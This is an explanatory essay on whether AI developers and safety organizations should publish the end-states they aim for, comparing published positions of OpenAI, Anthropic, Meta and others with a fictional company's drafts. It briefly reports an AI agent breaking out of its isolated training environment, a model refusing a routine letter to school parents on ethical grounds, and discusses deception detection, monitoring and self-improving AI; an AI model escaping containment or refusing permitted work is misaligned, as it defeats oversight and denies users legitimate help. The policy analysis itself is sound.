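# Should AI developers publish the end-states they are aiming for?

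## What it means to publish an end-state

An end-state is the lasting arrangement of the world that an organization wants once very powerful AI exists, including who holds power, what AI may do, and what people still decide. An end-state statement is a public document that says which end-state an organization is working toward. Several companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They are also preparing for superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Safety organizations want to steer, slow or stop this work. All of these organizations publish a lot about themselves. It is hard to discuss whether they should also publish their end-states, partly because so many documents resemble an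 end-state statement without being one.

### Five documents

Take an invented company, Merrow, which is building AGI and has published five documents about its intentions.

Merrow's one-line mission statement is "We build advanced AI for the good of all people." Mission statements are usually too general to show which end-state their writers have in mind. A company could adopt this one whether it hoped to have a machine govern the world or to keep AI as a tool for doctors and engineers.

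A charter is a longer founding document of principles or promises, such as the one OpenAI published in 2018. Merrow's founders promised in their charter that no single investor would ever hold a majority of votes and that profits above a ceiling would go to a public fund. Those promises limit only Merrow, not the rest of the world.

Merrow also has a model rulebook, a published account of how a company wants its AI models to behave. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are real examples. Merrow's models must not deceive users, must accept being switched off, and must refuse to help anyone seize a government by force. The rule about seizing governments comes closest to describing an end-state, because it blocks one way of reaching one kind of world. But a rulebook only covers how models behave, and every model in the world could behave perfectly while nearly all income went to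 the three firms that owned them.

A company may also publish a safety framework, which sets out what it will test and do as its models become more dangerous. Merrow tests each new model for skill at hacking and tightens security if the model scores above a certain level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a real case from August 7, 2026, when preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine it to higher-security research environments. The framework determined where Astra could run but didn't address what kind of society its successors should serve.

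Merrow could keep every promise in these four documents and still end up in very different worlds. In one, Merrow's own AI administers most of the economy under a conscientious board. In another, forty governments each run a superintelligence under a treaty. In a third, everyone stops at AI about as able as a good scientist and goes no further for a century. Employees, customers and the public would learn from Merrow's fifth document, the end-state statement, which of these worlds the company is trying to bring about.

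### Five questions

A company can put the heading "Our vision" on anything, so readers need a better test than the title. A real end-state statement answers five questions:

1. Who holds power afterward?
2. How capable may AI become?
3. What do people still decide?
4. Who chooses the end-state?
5. What would make the organization stop or change course?

Power comes first on the list because AI may remove what has so far forced rulers to bargain with the ruled. Ball (2026) explains how in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team that carries a notice that the views are the author's own. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police willing to serve, and taxpayers willing to pay. If machines do the fighting and data centers bring in the revenue, a state can manage without either kind of consent, and people could lose their influence even while elections continue.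 So an answer has to name who holds power and what checks them, because a promise to share the benefits only addresses income. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes company leaders who talk of curing cancer and solving energy but leave the arrangement of power for later. Abundance also doesn't end rivalry over positional goods, such as status, which one person can gain only at another's expense.

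A company that wants a permanent ceiling on AI capability and a company that wants no ceiling are working toward different worlds, even if their next products are identical. OpenAI's leaders approached this question on November 30, 2026, when they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. They did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would follow a breach, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

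How capable AI is doesn't determine which decisions people still make. A parole board could give a mediocre system the final word or use a brilliant one only for advice. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, rule out automating everything and expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. To make that specific enough to dispute, a developer would have to list the decisions that stay with people and say whether people could reclaim a decision after handing it to AI.

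Who chooses the end-state is a different question from who holds power in it, though the two are easily confused. A company could design a flawless democracy for the whole world without asking anyone's permission, and a parliament could legitimately vote to give one company lasting authority. OpenAI's November proposal, as Constantin reports it, leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But society has no voting procedure of its own, so a full answer would name the legislature, treaty or referendum through which it would decide.

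*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a template for answering the question about stopping. It asks each developer to explain which features of its situation make it build something that it believes could cause human extinction, and to name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His condition is a belief held inside Anthropic, so outsiders cannot verify when it has changed.

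An organization can publish an end-state without describing a perfect society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the long-run future, compares three approaches. A utopian works out the ideal society and aims at it. A piecemeal reformer fixes the most urgent problem, then the next. Forethought prefers viatopia, an intermediate condition from which society can steer toward a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a process that should produce good outcomes. The five questions apply equally to an intermediate condition, because someone still holds power in it and AI still has some level of ability.

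An organization that favors piecemeal reform may have no end-state, in which case the honest thing to do is to say so publicly. Forethought doubts that piecemeal reform can get anyone through the arrival of superintelligence, because many huge problems would come at once and nobody could rank them without some sense of direction.

### Two drafts from the same directors

Suppose Merrow's directors, who are decent and worried people, write this:

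> Merrow is working toward a future in which advanced AI benefits everyone. Power should be broadly shared. AI should become as capable as it safely can, and people must stay in control of what matters. Society as a whole should decide where this technology goes. If the risks ever outweigh the benefits, we will change course.

The draft touches on all five subjects, in order, and answers none of the questions. Shared among whom? "As capable as it safely can" puts the ceiling wherever Merrow judges safety to end. The directors do not list what matters, or explain how society is to decide, or name anyone other than themselves to weigh the risks. Now suppose that the same directors, with the same intentions, try again:

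> Merrow is working toward a world in which no company or state controls more than a fifth of the computing power behind the most capable AI, and an international inspectorate publishes the figures. AI may equal the best human specialists in any field, but nobody trains a system whose work human reviewers cannot check. Only elected governments decide on war, criminal punishment and any change to these limits. We will put this plan to our home country's legislature by 2029 and abandon it if the legislature rejects it. We will stop training new models if two of our three outside evaluators report that they cannot detect deception in the latest one.

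A quick way to tell the drafts apart is to check whether the text excludes a world that somebody wants. Hardly anybody wants a world that the vague draft excludes, but the specific draft excludes many that people do want. A patient with a disease no specialist has been able to cure may resent the ceiling on ability. A government that hopes to dominate AI will oppose the one-fifth rule, and people abroad may ask why Merrow's home legislature should speak for them. Readers of the vague draft would have had no reason to raise these objections to Merrow's actual plan.

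Even the specific draft has gaps. Somebody has to define "the most capable AI", and the inspectors would become powerful in their own right.

### Three choices behind the yes-or-no question

In deciding whether to publish its end-state, Merrow also has to decide how specific the statement should be, how binding it should be, and whether to use it to declare a decision or to invite one.

Scholars of international law distinguish specificity from bindingness. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements by their obligation (whether the rule legally binds the parties), their precision (how unambiguously it defines the required conduct) and their delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation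 in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Vienna Convention of 1985, on the ozone layer, bound the states that joined it, but its language was mostly general and even hortatory. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later.

Abbott and colleagues wrote about states, and companies are subject to different law, but precision and legal force are separate for companies too. Merrow could post its specific draft on a blog, where it would have no legal force. Or it could write the vague draft into its legal charter, which would create a legal duty too vague for anyone to show a breach. Public benefit corporations do something similar. They are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. The ozone agreements also suggest that a developer could commit early to a general aim and add precision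 as knowledge improves, an option that a plain yes or no leaves out.

A promise is weaker when whoever makes it also judges whether it has been kept. In the specific draft, Merrow leaves the judgment about deception to outside evaluators, which strengthens the promise, though less so if Merrow can replace them.

Ball's essay is much closer to an invitation than a declaration. It asks how free society should be restructured, promises debate and does not speak for the company. OpenAI's *Our principles* falls in between, stating the company's position and promising transparency about when, how and why its principles change. An organization can also commit firmly to a procedure while leaving the outcome open. For example, Merrow might promise to train nothing beyond a stated level until a citizens' assembly had reported, without saying what it hoped the assembly would recommend.

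An end-state can come with an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary to reduce the risk of lock-in, in which a choice about the long-term future becomes very hard for later people to reverse.

Some disagreements about publishing look smaller once the choices are separated. A person who wants developers to publish may picture a detailed draft that the public can amend, while an opponent pictures a company announcing a fixed plan for the world. Both could favor the draft and reject the fixed plan.

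### Aims, research and code

Publishing an aim is also different from publishing research, code or model weights (the numbers inside a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes several kinds of openness, which vary in degree and have different effects. When a leading developer releases its algorithms and code, rivals catch up, and the leader then finds it harder to pause for safety work. Publishing goals doesn't give rivals that kind of technical help, and Bostrom considers openness about goals generally welcome. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, separates technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and who sits on an ethics board.

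A developer can be open about its research and closed about its end-state, or the reverse. *Total research transparency would be nice*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, considers a regime in which, roughly, everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment they can run. A company could follow that rule for years without disclosing what world it wanted. Merrow could publish its specific draft and keep all its code secret.

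The separation is not quite complete. Bostrom allows for separate policies only to the extent that openness about one thing reveals little about another, and rivals can partly infer from a ceiling on capability what Merrow expects to be able to build. Bostrom is more doubtful about openness on capabilities, because it helps society prepare but may also intensify a race.

### Why now, and why safety organizations too

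The question is more urgent than it was in 2017. In their November 2026 post, OpenAI's leaders looked ahead to superintelligence and called for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) for every workday of human labor; before June the ratio was below one. These workdays measure running time, not results, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing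 ability to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, the time left to choose an end-state deliberately is shrinking. Forethought warns that without a positive vision, the world will get whatever markets and geopolitics happen to produce. OpenAI holds that AGI must be democratically governed and that this requires an informed public debate about capabilities, risks and safeguards, but voters could be informed about all three without knowing what kind of world the developer wants.

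Safety organizations face the same question because they seek influence over the same outcome. Lifland, of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. He then wants the US to negotiate hard for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland is clear about what would change the plan. The plan would also have large consequences for who holds power, because somebody has to watch the data centers during a slowdown and decide when it ends, and whoever is ahead when it starts may keep the lead.

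Safety organizations can also be captured, meaning that a narrow group, such as founders, investors or a government, turns an organization, or the AI it controls, to serve that group's ends. They have to please donors and court officials. An undisclosed aim does less damage at a safety organization than at a developer, because safety organizations don't build superintelligence themselves and must persuade governments or companies to act. That difference mostly disappears once the persuasion succeeds. If a pause were adopted, for example, the people who had backed it would have good reason to ask whether its designers had wanted ten years of delay or a permanent ban.

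## What developers and safety organizations have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each written at length about the future they hope AI will bring, but none has been as specific as the fictional company Merrow was in its second draft. They have also scattered their views across principles, plans, essays and rulebooks, so readers have to piece together what each company is aiming for.

### The texts and their answers

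OpenAI set out its current position in three 2026 texts: *Our principles* in April, *Built for broad benefit* in June and *People must remain in control of the future* in November. It had sketched some of the same ideas in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond* and *Governance of superintelligence*. Anthropic's position comes partly from *Claude's Constitution*, the rulebook it published for its Claude models in January 2026, and partly from Dario Amodei's essays, most recently *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the short statement *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 and the much longer *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026.

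Among safety organizations, the Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, explains its position in *The Problem* (2024). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, published the plan described earlier for a pause and a negotiated slowdown. In the table, "open" means the organization gives no answer or only a very general one.

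| | Who holds power afterward? | How capable may AI become? | What do people still decide? | Who chooses the end-state? | What would change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Many people, companies and countries; no shares or checks given | Limits relative to people, loosening over time; no figure | What is worth doing | "Democratic processes" and "society"; no procedure | Losing the ability to monitor models |
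| Anthropic and Amodei | No group that seizes power illegitimately, Anthropic included; democracies ahead of autocracies | No ceiling; a slower pace | Whether to correct, retrain or switch off AI, at least for now | Open; legislators would help set the pace | Coming to believe that safe AI is impossible |
| Meta | Individuals, each with a personal superintelligence; the US and its allies ahead of rivals | No ceiling | Their own goals, and the use of most AI computing | Individuals, through what they do with AI | Signs of harmful behavior in self-improving AI; no threshold |
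| Future of Life Institute | Open | Tools that people can control; superintelligence only on strict conditions | Whether superintelligence goes ahead | Scientists and the public; no procedure | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI | Open | Nothing smarter than humans this decade | Open | Open | Open |
| Lifland | Open | A pause, then slow development | Open | The US and China, by negotiation | Failed talks and a China determined to race |

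Four of these six organizations either don't say who chooses the end-state or give no procedure for choosing it. The developers refer to democracy, society or individual choice, but unlike Merrow, which offered its draft to a legislature, none of them names a body that could reject its plan. The safety organizations are vaguest about who would hold power afterward.

For several other developers, the best-known statement of aims is a mission statement. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI. Someone who shares any of these aims could still want any of the worlds that Merrow's mission statement allowed.

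### Spreading power

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all want to keep power out of the hands of a few, and Zuckerberg has the most developed account of how to do it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when litigants often differ in skill and resources. He reasons the same way about computer security and business. People with competing interests would check one another, as well as companies and governments. Zuckerberg thinks a single benevolent superintelligence is impossible, because people's values conflict and one system would have to favor some over others.

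The example depends on everyone having an equally good lawyer, which Meta doesn't plan to provide. The company would give a free version to billions of people and auction additional computing power. Zuckerberg expects the auction to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but an auction measures value by what people can pay. A tenant using the free version could face a landlord whose lawyer had bought a thousand times as much computing power to prepare the case. That might still be fairer than the tenant having no lawyer, but it isn't the balance Zuckerberg describes.

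He also makes exceptions for the state. He wants the people who defend society against criminals and terrorists to always have more power and resources than their opponents, and sometimes more advanced models. He wants America and its allies to lead other countries. He recognizes the risk of government tyranny and proposes one protection against it, a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what a person's AI agent knows. But he doesn't say how large the state's advantage should be, and a government powerful enough to stop every criminal might also be able to ignore its citizens.

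Zuckerberg writes less about Meta's own power in his essay. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Advertisers would pay a lot to influence an agent that understands everything its user cares about, so users need to know how Meta would earn money from it.

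Altman and Pachocki also rely on wide access. One of OpenAI's three main goals is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI to use however they choose. But OpenAI is also preparing for superintelligence, and giving everyone an AGI doesn't settle who would run the stronger systems. If a few companies or governments ran superintelligence while everybody else had AGI, OpenAI would have met its goal and most people could still be badly outmatched. Zuckerberg is clearer on this point. He thinks the greatest danger in keeping control over AI is that leading labs will train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

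OpenAI is also unclear about how many companies would be enough to keep power from concentrating. In April, Altman said he preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralized way to one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence. In November, OpenAI counted commercial competition among the things that help prevent a concentration of power. Three or four companies competing hard would provide that competition but would still be a small handful.

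Anthropic addresses power mainly through prohibitions. It tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* quotes Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. As Ball argues, rulers who have machines no longer need willing soldiers, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as those soldiers could have.

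This rule limits how people may gain power without determining who should have it. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone gained power through a fair process, can be held to account by institutions such as courts and elections, and acts openly. A company might win most of the world's business with better products and then be accountable to nobody. Claude would have to judge whether that was legitimate, and reasonable people would disagree.

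The rule may not cover every model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons. So Anthropic restrained a military customer, but it did so through its own negotiating position, which outsiders cannot read as they can the constitution. This gap is serious because armies are central to most seizures of power.

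Amodei also has a view of how countries should relate to one another. Semafor summarizes his 19,000-word essay of January 2026 as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In November he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In another essay, from June, he treated the balance of power between state and society as one of five areas of policy that AI forces governments to rethink. Addressing both concerns would require democracies to be strong enough to stay ahead of their rivals but too weak to dominate their own people, a difficulty that Zuckerberg's plan shares.

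### How far AI may go

The organizations disagree most clearly about limits on AI's abilities. OpenAI would set a limit that can be moved, Amodei would control the speed of development, Zuckerberg wants no limit, and the Future of Life Institute would stop short of superintelligence.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles on November 30: that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that has the goals its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, a developer could solve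 alignment and still need to limit how smart its AI becomes.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but "more capable" is hard to define. If a doctor working with AI counts as more capable, then better AI raises human ability, which loosens the limits, which permits better AI. OpenAI could avoid this circle by counting only what people can do unaided, but then the limits might hardly move for decades.

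To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the next, and so on. A lower value means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a value that no developer's model may go below.

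OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the original proposal on November 22. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki offered those figures as a forecast, not as the proposed limit. He was more concrete about what should allow developers to pass a limit, naming a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

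Davidmanheim objects that a common limit on perplexity would treat companies unequally, because Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that each model's log probabilities add up to −910. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.7, while one that divides it into 1,820 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.5 and seems much more advanced. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also need to test every model on the same text. Faisal points out that OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

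Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That seems slightly too harsh. A limit that can be changed later, such as a speed limit, still constrains people while it is in place. But drivers know what the speed limit is and don't set it themselves. Constantin found no figure, inspector or penalty in OpenAI's proposal, and Faisal found no timetable or mention of government, so as it stands, the proposal would constrain a developer only as much as that developer wanted.

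In June, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki supported an international organization that could coordinate the leading developers and help slow them down when necessary. OpenAI's leaders went further in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They also suggested that developers might agree on a yearly limit on how fast AI improves. Such an authority could enforce the November limits, but OpenAI has not connected the two proposals.

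Amodei wants to control the rate of AI progress but considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. He lists five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people setting the pace), and slower progress on the most capable models generally. A slower pace gives people more time to prevent accidents and change course, but it doesn't determine how capable AI will eventually become, so Anthropic could follow all five principles and still arrive at superintelligence.

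Amodei mostly describes the end-state as a list of benefits. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth, make people far richer and revive democracy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead other companies toward safer practices also encourages them to race toward superintelligence. Amodei grants that being ahead accelerates the field. That makes the lack of a limit on how capable models should become more important, since Anthropic's strategy works best when its own models are among the most capable in the world.

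Zuckerberg would let AI improve without limit and relies on people controlling most of it. He argues that a lab that doesn't give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind, but that the AI might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity. At that ratio, a system using one percent of the world's computing power would slightly outmatch everyone using the other 99 percent. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while people direct the "significant majority" of intelligence toward their own goals.

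By Zuckerberg's own figures, a majority of the computing power might not provide a majority of the intelligence. If people directed 90 percent of the world's computing power, and self-improving AI directed 10 percent but used it a hundred times as effectively, the AI would have about eleven times as much effective capacity as people. His plan works only if people's agents quickly receive the same improvements. He does not explain what would guarantee that, and he accepts that an AI might direct its own goals as long as the overall balance favors people.

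### Work and decisions left to people

In 2025, Zuckerberg distinguished Meta from others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on a "dole". OpenAI also rejects that future, but the two companies differ over how people would earn a living. Zuckerberg expects employment to grow over time because he thinks people will use AI to invent new products and start small businesses. OpenAI says governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in what AI produces. Neither company commits to a level of income for people or to a share of work that would remain for them.

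Altman and Pachocki want people to keep setting direction, making tradeoffs and applying judgment, while OpenAI's first goal is to automate AI research. The two aims can be compatible if human researchers choose the questions and AI does the experiments. They become harder to reconcile as AI gets better at choosing questions, since AI research consists largely of judging what to try. OpenAI says the automated researcher will remain steerable and accountable, but doesn't say which research decisions it would refuse to automate even if AI were better at making them.

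Zuckerberg's account covers decisions about a person's own life, such as what to learn, make or buy. He says much less about decisions people must make together. Two neighbors with personal superintelligences can each pursue their own goals, but they can't each decide separately whether their country goes to war. He points to democratic institutions as the model for balancing competing interests, but doesn't say whether AI could take over any of the decisions those institutions make.

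Anthropic is more explicit about reversibility. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down during the current period of AI development. It also warns against giving AI real-world power that people could not take back, and wants to avoid making such choices now. These aims are closer to an intermediate condition, such as Forethought's viatopia, than to a settled world. But Anthropic doesn't say when the current period would end or who would decide that AI had earned more independence.

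### Who decides, and what would make them stop

OpenAI has promised democratic decisions about AI for several years without choosing a method. In 2023, its leaders said they wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In April 2026, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just from AI labs, but he still named no process.

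Zuckerberg thinks nobody should choose for everybody. In his view, there is no single objective account of the best life, and distributing superintelligence lets people decide what matters to them. But some people would prefer a world without superintelligence, and distribution doesn't give them that choice. Even if they decline to use an agent, they still have to live among employers, neighbors and governments that use agents.

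Zuckerberg is more concrete about decisions within the company. He writes that it is in nobody's interest for him alone to decide how Meta deploys superintelligence. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a founder who controls the votes can replace directors. The directors would also review releases only after Meta had decided to build and distribute superintelligence.

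Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can amend it, whereas citizens or their representatives usually have some say in changing a national constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's appeals to constitutionalism risk obscuring who has the power to shape AI behavior and who is accountable for it. Belshaw thinks the quality of the document makes this worse, because it works well enough to make people complacent about who should be doing this work. Anthropic could reply that somebody has to train Claude now, before any public institution is ready to take over, and that publishing the constitution at least lets people criticize the values Anthropic has chosen. That justifies Anthropic writing the constitution for now, but not indefinitely.

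Altman and Brockman also write that they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of the future. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which outsiders could test if they had access. Constantin reports that an AI agent broke out of the isolated environment in which OpenAI was training it, and that the company paused work on its strongest models in September. According to Faisal, Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to make its next generation of models safer. Both companies have therefore accepted delays, but a temporary delay is weak evidence of what they would do if the problem looked permanent.

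Meta's conditions are looser. If a self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behavior, Zuckerberg wants the labs to "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He also warns that a policy delaying American model releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership, though he allows for longer delays when the US has a comfortable lead. How cautious the labs were would therefore depend partly on how close China was. Lifland would also give up on a slowdown if China were close.

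### What safety organizations want instead

MIRI's position is mainly about prevention. Its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and they would be uncomfortable ruling out that such AI will arrive within a year or two. They cite a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei both signed it. People who are building superintelligence and people who want to stop it can agree that extinction would be terrible, so readers can't tell from Altman's and Amodei's signatures which world they want.

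In Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responds to Zuckerberg's August essay by describing Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He prefers a "pro-human path" on which controllable AI tools bring individual flourishing and scientific breakthroughs, and he wants governments to pause advanced AI development. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

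By setting those conditions, the institute says more about changing course than most developers do, although it would still need to explain who measures a scientific consensus and how much public support is enough. Like the companies' visions, its positive vision leaves open who would own the technology and how it would be used. A handful of firms could own the controllable tools, and a government could use them to watch its citizens.

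An organization may have good reasons to say only what it opposes. A coalition for a pause can include religious conservatives, trade unions and computer scientists who agree on very little else, and a detailed end-state might drive some of them away. But a lasting ban also requires giving someone the power to enforce it. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They had an interest in that conclusion, and monitoring large data centers may be much less intrusive than monitoring everyone. Supporters of a permanent ban should still explain to the public what the inspectors could see, whom they could punish and who could remove them.

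### Similar words for different worlds

Microsoft and Meta both say that they want superintelligence to serve people. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who called its goal "humanist superintelligence" that would work in the service of people and humanity. Announcing the team in November 2025, Suleyman described AI with limited autonomy, aimed at particular problems such as medical diagnosis. Such a system could diagnose patients better than any doctor without being able to run a hospital. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants an agent that knows a person's whole life and works on their behalf day and night.

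AI developers use "empowerment" to support opposite policies on limiting AI. OpenAI's leaders call it both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to restrict how far superintelligence exceeds people. Altman can also imagine periods in which OpenAI would trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Zuckerberg thinks that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads toward centralization, so he treats most restrictions as losses of empowerment. Two governments could both aim for empowerment and still disagree about whether to allow a model that helps people design new molecules.

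The deepest disagreement is over "alignment". Zuckerberg wants an agent to share its user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety boundaries. He complains that a leading model refused to help someone write to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful like a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job, and to avoid unethical or deceptive acts. If a campaign manager asked for a thousand legal but misleading messages, Claude should refuse. An agent that followed Zuckerberg's description might write them, and Zuckerberg would rely on the voters' own agents to expose the deception.

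Each approach has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. If every agent only serves its user, honest people need agents as good as those of the people trying to fool them. If millions of people use a model with a conscience, the company that wrote its values influences what they can all do.

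## The arguments for publishing

When companies describe different end-states in the same words, outsiders find it hard to support them, oppose them or notice when they change course. Three arguments for publishing an end-state, based on accountability, legitimacy and resistance to capture, start from this difficulty. They don't all support publishing the same kind of statement. Publishing also has drawbacks, which could outweigh these arguments even if they are sound.

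### Accountability

The argument from accountability runs roughly like this:

1. Organizations whose work could reshape everyone's life should answer to outsiders for where they are taking the world.
2. Outsiders can judge this only by comparing what an organization does with what it is trying to bring about.
3. They cannot make the comparison if they don't know the aim, or know it only in words that fit any conduct.
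4. Therefore these organizations should publish their aims, in terms specific enough to compare with their conduct.

Suppose Merrow agrees to supply its best models to one country's army and no other. Its mission is to build AI "for the good of all people", and a spokesperson could use those words to defend either signing the contract or refusing it. Readers of Merrow's specific draft could check whether the contract pushes that country's share of the computing power behind the most capable AI above a fifth.

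In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google, explained why general principles are a poor basis for this kind of comparison. They observed that many AI developers had adopted ethics principles, but that these were not binding, it was often unclear what they required, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following them. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions that surround flying, rather than aircraft makers' publicity campaigns about safety.

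Brundage and colleagues were mainly concerned with the safety, security, fairness and privacy of AI systems, which are easier to check than an end-state. Nobody can verify in 2026 that Merrow will share power in 2045, but people can check parts of a specific statement much sooner. They could easily check whether Merrow went to its legislature by 2029. Brundage and colleagues also recommend measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses, and Merrow's inspectorate would need that kind of measurement to police the one-fifth limit. People couldn't check whether the directors sincerely want the world they describe.

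Vague aims also cause trouble among researchers. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that people who use the term AGI wrongly assume they share a goal. They also object to presenting a political choice as a technical one. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, describes AGI as able to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the measure of success. They also warn of "generality debt", which researchers incur when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A company does the same when it promises that AGI will help with everything but doesn't say what AGI should never do.

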